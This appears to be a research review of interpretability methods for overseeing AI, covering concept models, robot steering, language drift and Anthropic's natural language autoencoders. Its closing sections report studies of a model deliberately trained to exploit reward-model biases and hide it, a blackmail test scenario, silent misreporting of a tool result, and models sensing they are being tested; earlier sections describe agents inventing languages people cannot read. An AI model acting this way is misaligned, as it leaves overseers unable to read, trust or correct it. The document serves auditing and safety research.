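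He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions: the part of the representation that holds no named concept must contain the information that the named concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept must be in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers when every named concept is set to its true value.

His main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had only the 22 named units. The other also had 500 unnamed units and was trained with the extra loss.

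| Measure | Named units only | With 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of concept scores (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Correcting concepts also improved the second model's answers. For each species, he compared the five units with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two copies of the first model with different random starts shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap fell to 2.0. He asks why we should call the first model interpretable but not the second.

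For at least a quarter of the birds, the second model is right and the first is wrong, and the unnamed units made the difference. For those birds, an overseer could see perfectly accurate values for the 22 concepts and still not have an explanation of the answer. The overlap in weights doesn't rule this out, because many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. If every unit had an activation of 1, five named weights of 2 would contribute 10, while 500 unnamed weights of 0.1 would contribute 50.

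Successful corrections are weak evidence too. Espinosa Zarlenga also applied his loss to an ordinary network whose training loss used concept labels only through the interventions themselves. People could then improve the network's answers by setting 22 of its neurons, but it remained opaque in other respects.

The paper also sets aside the objection that matters most for safety, that unnamed channels can carry shortcuts, and treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. It accepts that leakage can badly damage interventions when the inputs change. Suppose a model has named units for "stretcher" and "siren" and an unnamed unit that responds to striped vans. It could classify ambulances well and accept corrections, then fail on a motorcycle ambulance because the unnamed unit didn't respond, and the named units would not show the reason.

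His argument does succeed against a blanket ban on leakage, because the model without leakage is wrong about more than half the birds, and a readable account of a wrong answer is of little use. But extra information hidden inside a unit called "red body" makes the name misleading. Putting that information in a separate unnamed channel avoids this problem, and an overseer can at least ask how much of each answer came through the channel.

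### Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has built a language model whose design makes it possible to study that question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked tokens within 64-token blocks instead of generating text strictly from left to right.

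The concepts came from a language model, which described 44 million passages with short tags. About 14 million of the tags were distinct. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label the whole training text, one passage at a time.

People found the language model's names for concepts reasonable. Eight raters saw the words most typical of a concept and scored how well several names fitted it, for 34 concepts in all. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less certain. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is barely present.

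Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, it splits its internal vector *h* into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts. The second, *û*, is a weighted sum of directions for unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 100,000 of these. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

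Steerling-8B's concept module divides the vector *h* into labelled portions but doesn't restrict what reaches the output layer. Substituting the definition of the residual *ε* gives *h̄* = *h*, so when the model runs, the output layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without any concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design in which every prediction must go through concepts, but the model's equations don't require that. Any restriction has to come from training, which randomly drops the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

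### How much goes through the unnamed parts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of the output. If a token's score receives *a* from named concepts, *b* from unnamed ones and *r* from the residual, the concepts' share is

$$1-\frac{|r|}{|a|+|b|+|r|}$$

and the reported figure is the average share over many predictions.

This calculation treats named and unnamed concepts the same way. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the result would be 0.875, though only an eighth of the total came from named concepts. Contributions that cancel each other also count. With 3 from named concepts, −3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual, the result would be 0.86, though the token's whole score equals the residual's contribution.

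One of the training losses also pushes information towards the unnamed concepts, by teaching them to reproduce everything in *h* that the named concepts don't explain. A high total therefore shows that this loss worked, but the named concepts may account for only a small share of it. Without separate figures for the named and unnamed concepts, we can't tell how much of the output an overseer could read.

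Evidence about the residual also conflicts. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing it has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Yet Madsen and colleagues kept it because smaller models trained without it were noticeably less capable. Both can be true, since a model might need the residual during training and rely on it less afterwards, or need it mainly for tasks outside those benchmarks.

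Leakage could also affect the named part. Madsen and colleagues recognise that training a model to predict text favours putting extra information into the named concepts. To guard against this, they fed the output layer the annotator's labels instead of the model's own concept scores, always at the start of the main training run and half the time by its end. They phased the labels out during the last 150 billion tokens so that the model would work as it does in use. None of their four main interpretability measures tests for leakage into named concepts.

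One result suggests that a concept's direction can influence words its name wouldn't lead anyone to expect. The first method for suppressing a concept was to subtract its direction from the output. For "academic and commercial publishing", this made publishing words less likely but also made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The current method avoids this side effect by subtracting only the part of the direction that favours the concept's own words, but the direction itself still influences the unexpected ones.

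### Whether alignment improves with scale

The company claims that larger models match human concepts better. Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with different amounts of computing power and found that all four measures improved as that amount increased.

To measure what they call concept alignment, the researchers find the tokens that each named direction promotes most and have a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well those tokens fit the name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77. Extrapolating from the smaller models had given 3.87, or 3.97 under a second formula that treats model size and training data separately. Under the second formula, alignment depends mostly on the amount of training text and hardly on model size. But in Steerling-8B's main run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and had slipped to 3.73 by the end. The researchers attribute other late problems in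 that run to their training schedule, which may have affected alignment too.

The smallest models may also make the trend look steeper than it is. Every model had the same concept list, so the concept module took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say this makes the smallest models worse at predicting text, and it could easily lower their interpretability scores too.

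Another of the four measures is the loss for detecting named concepts, which is 0.002 for Steerling-8B. This low loss is weak evidence of accurate detection, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. The annotator assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a passage, so a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would already have a loss of about 0.0022. The announcement reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, though this also measures agreement with an automatic annotator rather than with people.

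The best evidence that the named directions affect the model's output is that people can steer the model with them. Adding a concept's direction to the internal vector should make the text express that concept. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2, and the table gives the average scores over 72 random concepts.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
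| Naming the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the direction, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the direction, final base model | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding a concept's direction produced more of the concept than asking for it did, but clearly lowered quality. After the main run, adding the direction had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to its directions, and the scores rose. The directions therefore became better controls partly because of this training, and a direction that reliably produces a concept doesn't necessarily show when the model is using that concept.

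The design of Steerling-8B lowers its performance moderately, if at all. The model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%.

All this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which also wrote the concept list, trained the annotator and chose the measures. An outside group could learn a lot by reporting the named share of each prediction separately, then switching off all the unnamed parts to see how well the model still writes. It could also show people the active named concepts and ask them to predict how the text would change if one were removed.

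## Whether agents trained with language act on the concepts read in them

An overseer can check whether a feature in an agent is named correctly by watching how the agent behaves. If a robot uses a "basket" feature to decide where to put things, moving the basket should change where the robot reaches. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that instructions create such features, because an agent that people repeatedly ask to grasp red objects will come to focus on colour.

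### Agents that learn to predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence that words can change what an agent acts on. Its agents learned by reinforcement, meaning from rewards rather than examples to copy. Each agent was in a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be the only green one, while each shape and each texture was shared by two objects. The agent therefore had to compare all four objects to find out which property mattered.

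Some agents also had to predict sentences. When an agent was next to an object, the sentence described the object, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. After the agent made a choice, the sentence explained why it was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The part of the network that produced sentences and the part that chose movements used the same memory, so learning to explain could change the information available for choosing. The agents did not receive the sentences as input and did not need them during tests.

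In a harder version, the agent could use a wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture. It had three trials to discover which property earned rewards, then had to choose the right object in a fourth trial without the wand. The table shows how often agents chose correctly. Guessing among four objects would be correct 25% of the time.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
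| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Wand, easy levels | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Wand, hard levels | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Extra training signal alone doesn't explain these gains. Random sentences unrelated to the room didn't help. When the sentences described the room but ignored what the agent was doing, agents learned the basic task more slowly and didn't learn the wand task. Learning to reconstruct the whole image wasn't enough either, though it provides far more information than a sentence. Giving agents the explanations as input also didn't help.

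Another experiment tested which properties the agents acted on. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so all three properties predicted the reward equally well. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one property chose the object unique in that property in 95.5% of tests for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture.

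The rewards were identical, so the words determined which property the agents used. A model could similarly learn either a "patient transport" feature or a "striped van" feature, and this result suggests that explanations mentioning patients could favour the first.

These tests measured the agents' choices rather than their activations, so they don't show that a person could find "texture" inside an agent. Predicting the right word didn't guarantee acting on it, since the agents that learned to explain texture chose something else in about 14% of tests. Lampinen and colleagues think targets without language would probably work too if they picked out the same properties. In that case, the benefit would come from human categories rather than words.

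### How a vision-language-action model is built

To build a robot that follows written commands, engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text. They train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. The model receives camera images and the command as tokens, processes them together in a transformer, and learns to output the movement that came next in the recording. A movement is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

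*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In models such as OpenVLA, the language model itself outputs movements, using special tokens in place of words. In models such as π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, a second transformer called the action expert generates the movements. The action expert starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a smooth series of movements, using the vision-language model's activations as input.

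The training loss rewards only reproducing the recorded movements. If the camera image is enough to predict those movements, the model can reproduce them without using the instruction.

### Neurons that promote words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked inside such models for concepts left over from the earlier training on language. Part of each transformer layer computes

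$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

where *aᵢ(x)* is the activation of neuron *i* and *wᵢ* is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying that step to *wᵢ* alone gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes. One neuron in PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0 and π0.5, promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

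Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and looked for a common pattern in at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. They found such patterns about as often in the robot model as in PaliGemma. They conclude that robot training repurposed fewer than 25% of these neurons for action, and that many of the others still represent concepts people can name.

But a neuron might promote the same words as before only because nothing in the robot training changed it. The robot model no longer outputs words, so a neuron that promotes "slow" may not affect the robot's speed.

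The researchers chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons that promote words for "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA performed ten simulated tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. This shows that the neurons influence movement, but the test compared the two groups only with each other, so the "slow" neurons could account for the whole difference.

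Tests with a real robot arm suggest that agents trained with language might act on the concepts read in them. Intervening on the "slow" neurons slowed the movements the model proposed, and intervening on the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, but the results for "fast" and "high" resembled those with no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its usual movements as fast and high. Buurmeijer and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they applied the method to π0.5 in simulation. The method kept the robot from lifting an object more than 10 cm in about 74% of episodes, but it never made the robot lift one at least 20 cm. An overseer who relied on the names would expect the method to work in both directions.

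### Replaying one task's activations in another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced much larger parts of the computation. They studied five vision-language-action models over more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. In their main experiment, they recorded a model's activations during one task, such as putting soup in a basket. They then gave the model a different scene and instruction, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. The robot might look for soup in the new scene if the recorded activations represented the goal, but it should repeat its earlier path if they represented a path through space.

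To score a movement *a*, they compared it with the movements the model normally makes in the first task (A) and in the second (B):

$$\Delta=\cos(a,a_A)-\cos(a,a_B)$$

A positive value means the movement was more like the first task's. They excluded near-ties, where Δ was within 0.05 of zero.

| Model | Episodes | Followed the first task's path | Completed the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
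| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The scores for GR00T and SmolVLA are close to chance. When Grant and colleagues injected a random direction of the same size into π0.5, its movements were closer to the first task's about 46% of the time, because a meaningless movement is about equally likely to resemble either task. SmolVLA's score averages two very different results, 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language model. X-VLA's score leaves out the 60% of its steps that were near-ties.

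The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm and moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations injected, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. It closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movement programs tied to coordinates in the workspace. The injections alone don't show that the robots normally work this way. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every position that represents a movement. By then the network has almost finished computing the movement, and overwriting those layers removes most of the influence of the current camera image. The robot would therefore repeat the path even if earlier layers had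 located the soup by recognising it. Without injections, the arm could also find an object that had been moved.

A benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that ordinary behaviour depends on position. Slightly moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. The injections do show that the late layers represent a path rather than a goal. Someone who found a feature in those layers that was active whenever the robot reached for the soup might label it "soup", when it represented the place where the soup usually is.

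### Removing the instruction

Grant and colleagues also left the activations unchanged and gave the robots an empty instruction. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks divided into suites. In the goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In the object suite, the scene largely reveals which object to move. Each cell shows the success rate with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

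| Model | Object suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens, shows the contrast most clearly. With no instruction, it succeeded in 48 of 50 episodes in the object suite, so the instruction contributed almost nothing there. In the goal suite, it succeeded in only 6 of 50 (12%). That is about what we would expect from a model with no information about the goal, since a robot that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would succeed 10% of the time. With the correct instruction, it succeeded 98% of the time, which shows that it can follow instructions when the task requires them.

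A person given no instruction might also do the obvious task, so instructions that conflict with the scene are a better test. When the instruction named the wrong object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of object-suite episodes. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes. Prohibitions are probably rare in its training data, but someone giving the robot orders might not know that.

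SmolVLA is the exception among the five models. In the object suite, its success rate fell from 89.2% to zero when it was given no instruction. But a version trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded on 82% of the easy tasks with an empty instruction and 85% with the correct one. How much a model relies on instructions therefore seems to depend on its training tasks as well as its design.

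### Encoded information and used information

Even where the instruction barely affected behaviour, the activations contained information about it. Probes on each model's late layers classified the type of instruction it had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy.

Information is encoded if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes what the model does. Suppose a robot's activations contain a number *v* for what the scene suggests and a number *l* for what the instruction asks. Each is +1 for soup, −1 for milk and 0 for no preference. The robot takes the soup if the following score is positive and the milk if it is negative:

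$$s=3v+l$$

A probe can read *l* perfectly. If the scene suggests neither object, *s* = *l* and the robot follows the instruction. If the scene suggests milk and the instruction asks for soup, *s* = −3 + 1 = −2 and the robot takes the milk. An overseer who predicted the robot's behaviour from *l* would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

Training can easily produce such weights. When the scene and the instruction always agree in the recordings, the loss is the same whichever one the model follows. The odd-one-out agents had a similarly ambiguous task when the correct object was unique in three ways at once. Those trained without explanations mostly followed colour, the easiest property to learn.

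Still, the encoded instruction affects the robot's behavior. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and edited the activations in one early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. When they added a single direction, computed from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 of 150 without an edit and 6 of 150 with a random direction. Other edits to the vision-language part also restored the task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

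An overseer of π0.5 therefore has better reason to trust a goal read from those early layers than one read from a layer where nobody has tested edits. The edits worked in the goal suite, where the scene doesn't determine the goal, but they might fail when the scene strongly suggests another task.

### Steering with probes

A probe can also serve as a control. Buurmeijer and colleagues train a linear probe to predict some property of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it will lift an object, from the activations *x*:

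$$\hat\xi=W\cdot x+b$$

If the prediction exceeds a limit *ξ*_max, the smallest change to the activations that brings it back to the limit is

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

Suppose *W* = (3, 4), the predicted lift is 0.30 m and the limit is 0.20 m. Then *u* = −0.10 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.012, −0.016). Adding *u* changes the predicted lift by 3 × (−0.012) + 4 × (−0.016) = −0.10 m, which brings it down to the limit.

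They compared this on π0.5 with rewording the instruction and with activating the word-promoting neurons described by Häon and colleagues. The wine bottle test was run in simulation, and the others used a real robot arm.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Word neurons | Linear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
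| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Linear control worked best every time, while the word neurons made the robot much less likely to grasp the wine bottle as desired. But linear control only guarantees that the probe's prediction stays within the target range. In the mug test, the robot still put a finger in the coffee in 26% of trials.

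Successful linear control is also weak evidence that the robot has human concepts. The researchers fitted the probes to episodes of the unmodified robot, labelled by what it ended up doing. A direction that predicts whether the robot will choose the banana over the fork is useful in that scene, but it might not represent bananas in other scenes.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, show that a probe can be accurate and still be a poor way to control the model. Their probes read the current positions of two mugs from OpenVLA-OFT's activations, mostly quite accurately. But when the researchers moved the activations along directions from probes of this kind, four of the seven physical quantities they tested changed the wrong way. For example, steering towards a higher gripper position left the gripper 4.2 mm lower than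 steering towards a lower one.

They then computed directions that also accounted for how the model's output layers turn activations into movements. With a push of the same size, the gripper ended up 9.8 mm higher. Across all seven quantities, the new directions had the intended effect in 138 of 140 test situations.

### When rewards change what words mean

An agent's messages and plans can also stop meaning what they appear to mean. Researchers call this language drift. It matters because the case for language agents relies on people being able to understand the agents' written plans.

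Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured language drift with two translation programs. The first translated a French image caption into English, and the second translated that English into German. After both programs had learned to translate, the researchers trained them together, rewarding the first only for how well the second could produce the correct German. This reward did not require the first program's output to remain good English. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

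| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second program trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The German improved while the English score fell by more than half. Training the second program alone provided about 6 of the 8 points, so most of the improvement didn't require drift. A reward for fluency restored much of the English, but a fluent sentence may not keep its usual meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that two programs could use "democracy is a political system" as a code for two elephants and a lion. Rewarding messages that matched the image helped preserve the meaning and gave better German than rewarding fluency alone.

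In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used a different remedy. They repeatedly copied the agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and had the original imitate it. This reduced drift and improved task performance. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) trained agents to describe things to one another and found that the meanings of words shifted.

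A more recent study of language models, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), compared models rewarded only for correct final answers with models trained to imitate worked examples. It found more language drift in the rewarded models when the task was new to them. In one case, a small model trained on school mathematics problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

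They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, where limiting drift improved results, but the theorem concerns the best possible model rather than what training actually finds. Its definition of drift is also very broad. It measures how far the model's probabilities for its reasoning and answer are from those of people, using

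$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\pi)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *P* stands for people and *π* for the model. Suppose 90% of people give the right answer to a question and 10% give a wrong one. A model that gives the wrong answer with a probability of one in a million has a drift of about 1.06. At one in a trillion, the drift is about 2.44, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain. Yet no word has changed its meaning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that capable agents must use words in new senses.

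Agents can also abandon human language. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents handled a simulated emergency in which each had different information and could communicate only a limited amount. When given a chance to review how things had gone, some capable models developed new languages that people could not readily understand. These languages had their own grammar, and new agents could learn them.

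An overseer might ask another AI model to translate such messages, but a model that has not learned the language may be unable to help. Sullivan and Koller found that training runs drifted in different ways even when they started from the same model and used the same data.

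## Whether readable internals help overseers of language models

Language models learn from more text than any other kind of model, yet their activations are lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a way to turn those numbers into English. They train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. The two translation programs that passed French captions through English into German worked in much the same way, and their English deteriorated when only the German earned a reward. The text here could deteriorate too, because the reward depends only on the reconstructed activation.

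### From an activation to text and back

Researchers first run text through the target model, the model they want to understand. They record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale that vector to length one.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers insert the activation into the prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training tries to make this vector match the original:

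$$\mathcal L=\operatorname{average}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2,\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\operatorname{average}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs *h̄* and 1 if it makes no errors. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.50 for *h̄* and 0.15 for the reconstructions, FVE is 0.70.

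The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

An unprepared copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both copies on example descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

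### Why the reward doesn't require a true description

If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" whenever an activation concerned rabbits, and the reconstructor learned to treat "mouse" as "rabbit", the pair would earn the same reward as a pair that used "rabbit". The text doesn't have to be readable to earn the reward either. In some early runs without the example descriptions, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The verbalizer's starting point and a penalty for moving too far from it keep the text readable, but the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

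To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the pair doesn't rely much on exact wording or order. But these tests would miss the "mouse" code, because a description of a mouse is still about a mouse after these changes.

Their editing experiments provide better evidence that the words have their usual meanings. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation.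 About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

In another experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference, odd answers became more common. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it must have done more than make one word more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

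A good reconstruction may also reveal less about the model than it seems to. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, so a good summary of the text the target model read should produce a similar activation just by passing similar content through the same layers. The descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably score well on the tests they use to show that descriptions become more informative. Overseers usually have the text already, so they need the tool for what the text doesn't reveal.

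### Inventions in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. The descriptions were right more often about a text's theme than about names or quotations, and most of the false statements were related to the topic.

The reconstruction reward only weakly discourages such inventions. On average, deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one, so a wrong detail can earn a reward if it points the reconstructor towards the right topic. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training.

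Statements that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. They established this rule using statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Overseers care more about statements about a model's plans or suspicions, and the rule may not work as well for those.

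### Tracing faults to their causes

The best example of a description helping to find a real fault comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

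Based on the descriptions, the researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like this.

In another case, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had indeed contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92.

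The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive anyone. The attribution graphs support the account of the arithmetic but can't show whether this interpretation is correct. An overseer who saw the word "deception" in one description could easily have concluded that the model was planning to deceive someone.

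### An audit with a known answer

To test whether the tool helps find a hidden fault, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

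The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and use various tools, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals, such as sparse autoencoders.

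This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The tool mainly helped auditors connect strange behaviours to a common cause and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When auditors could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

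The verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. When a description named the paper, that information might have come from the verbalizer's weights as well as from the activation. This makes the audit weaker evidence that the activation itself contained what was in the description, though it hardly matters to an auditor, since the information is useful either way.

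The grading may also have favoured the tool. The researchers thought an earlier version of the rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That seems reasonable, but it probably helps auditors who have descriptions more than those who don't.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model can tell that it is a test, because the model may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in one run did not mention a test. But a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

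To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if an automatic grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Anthropic reports figures of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on its website.

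A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to testing, so the result is very sensitive to false positives. If the grader or the verbalizer produced a false positive in one description out of 1,000, about 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. At one in 200, the figure would be 22%. The low figures for real use matter because they show that such mistakes are rare there. In a set of 50 real coding sessions, only two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

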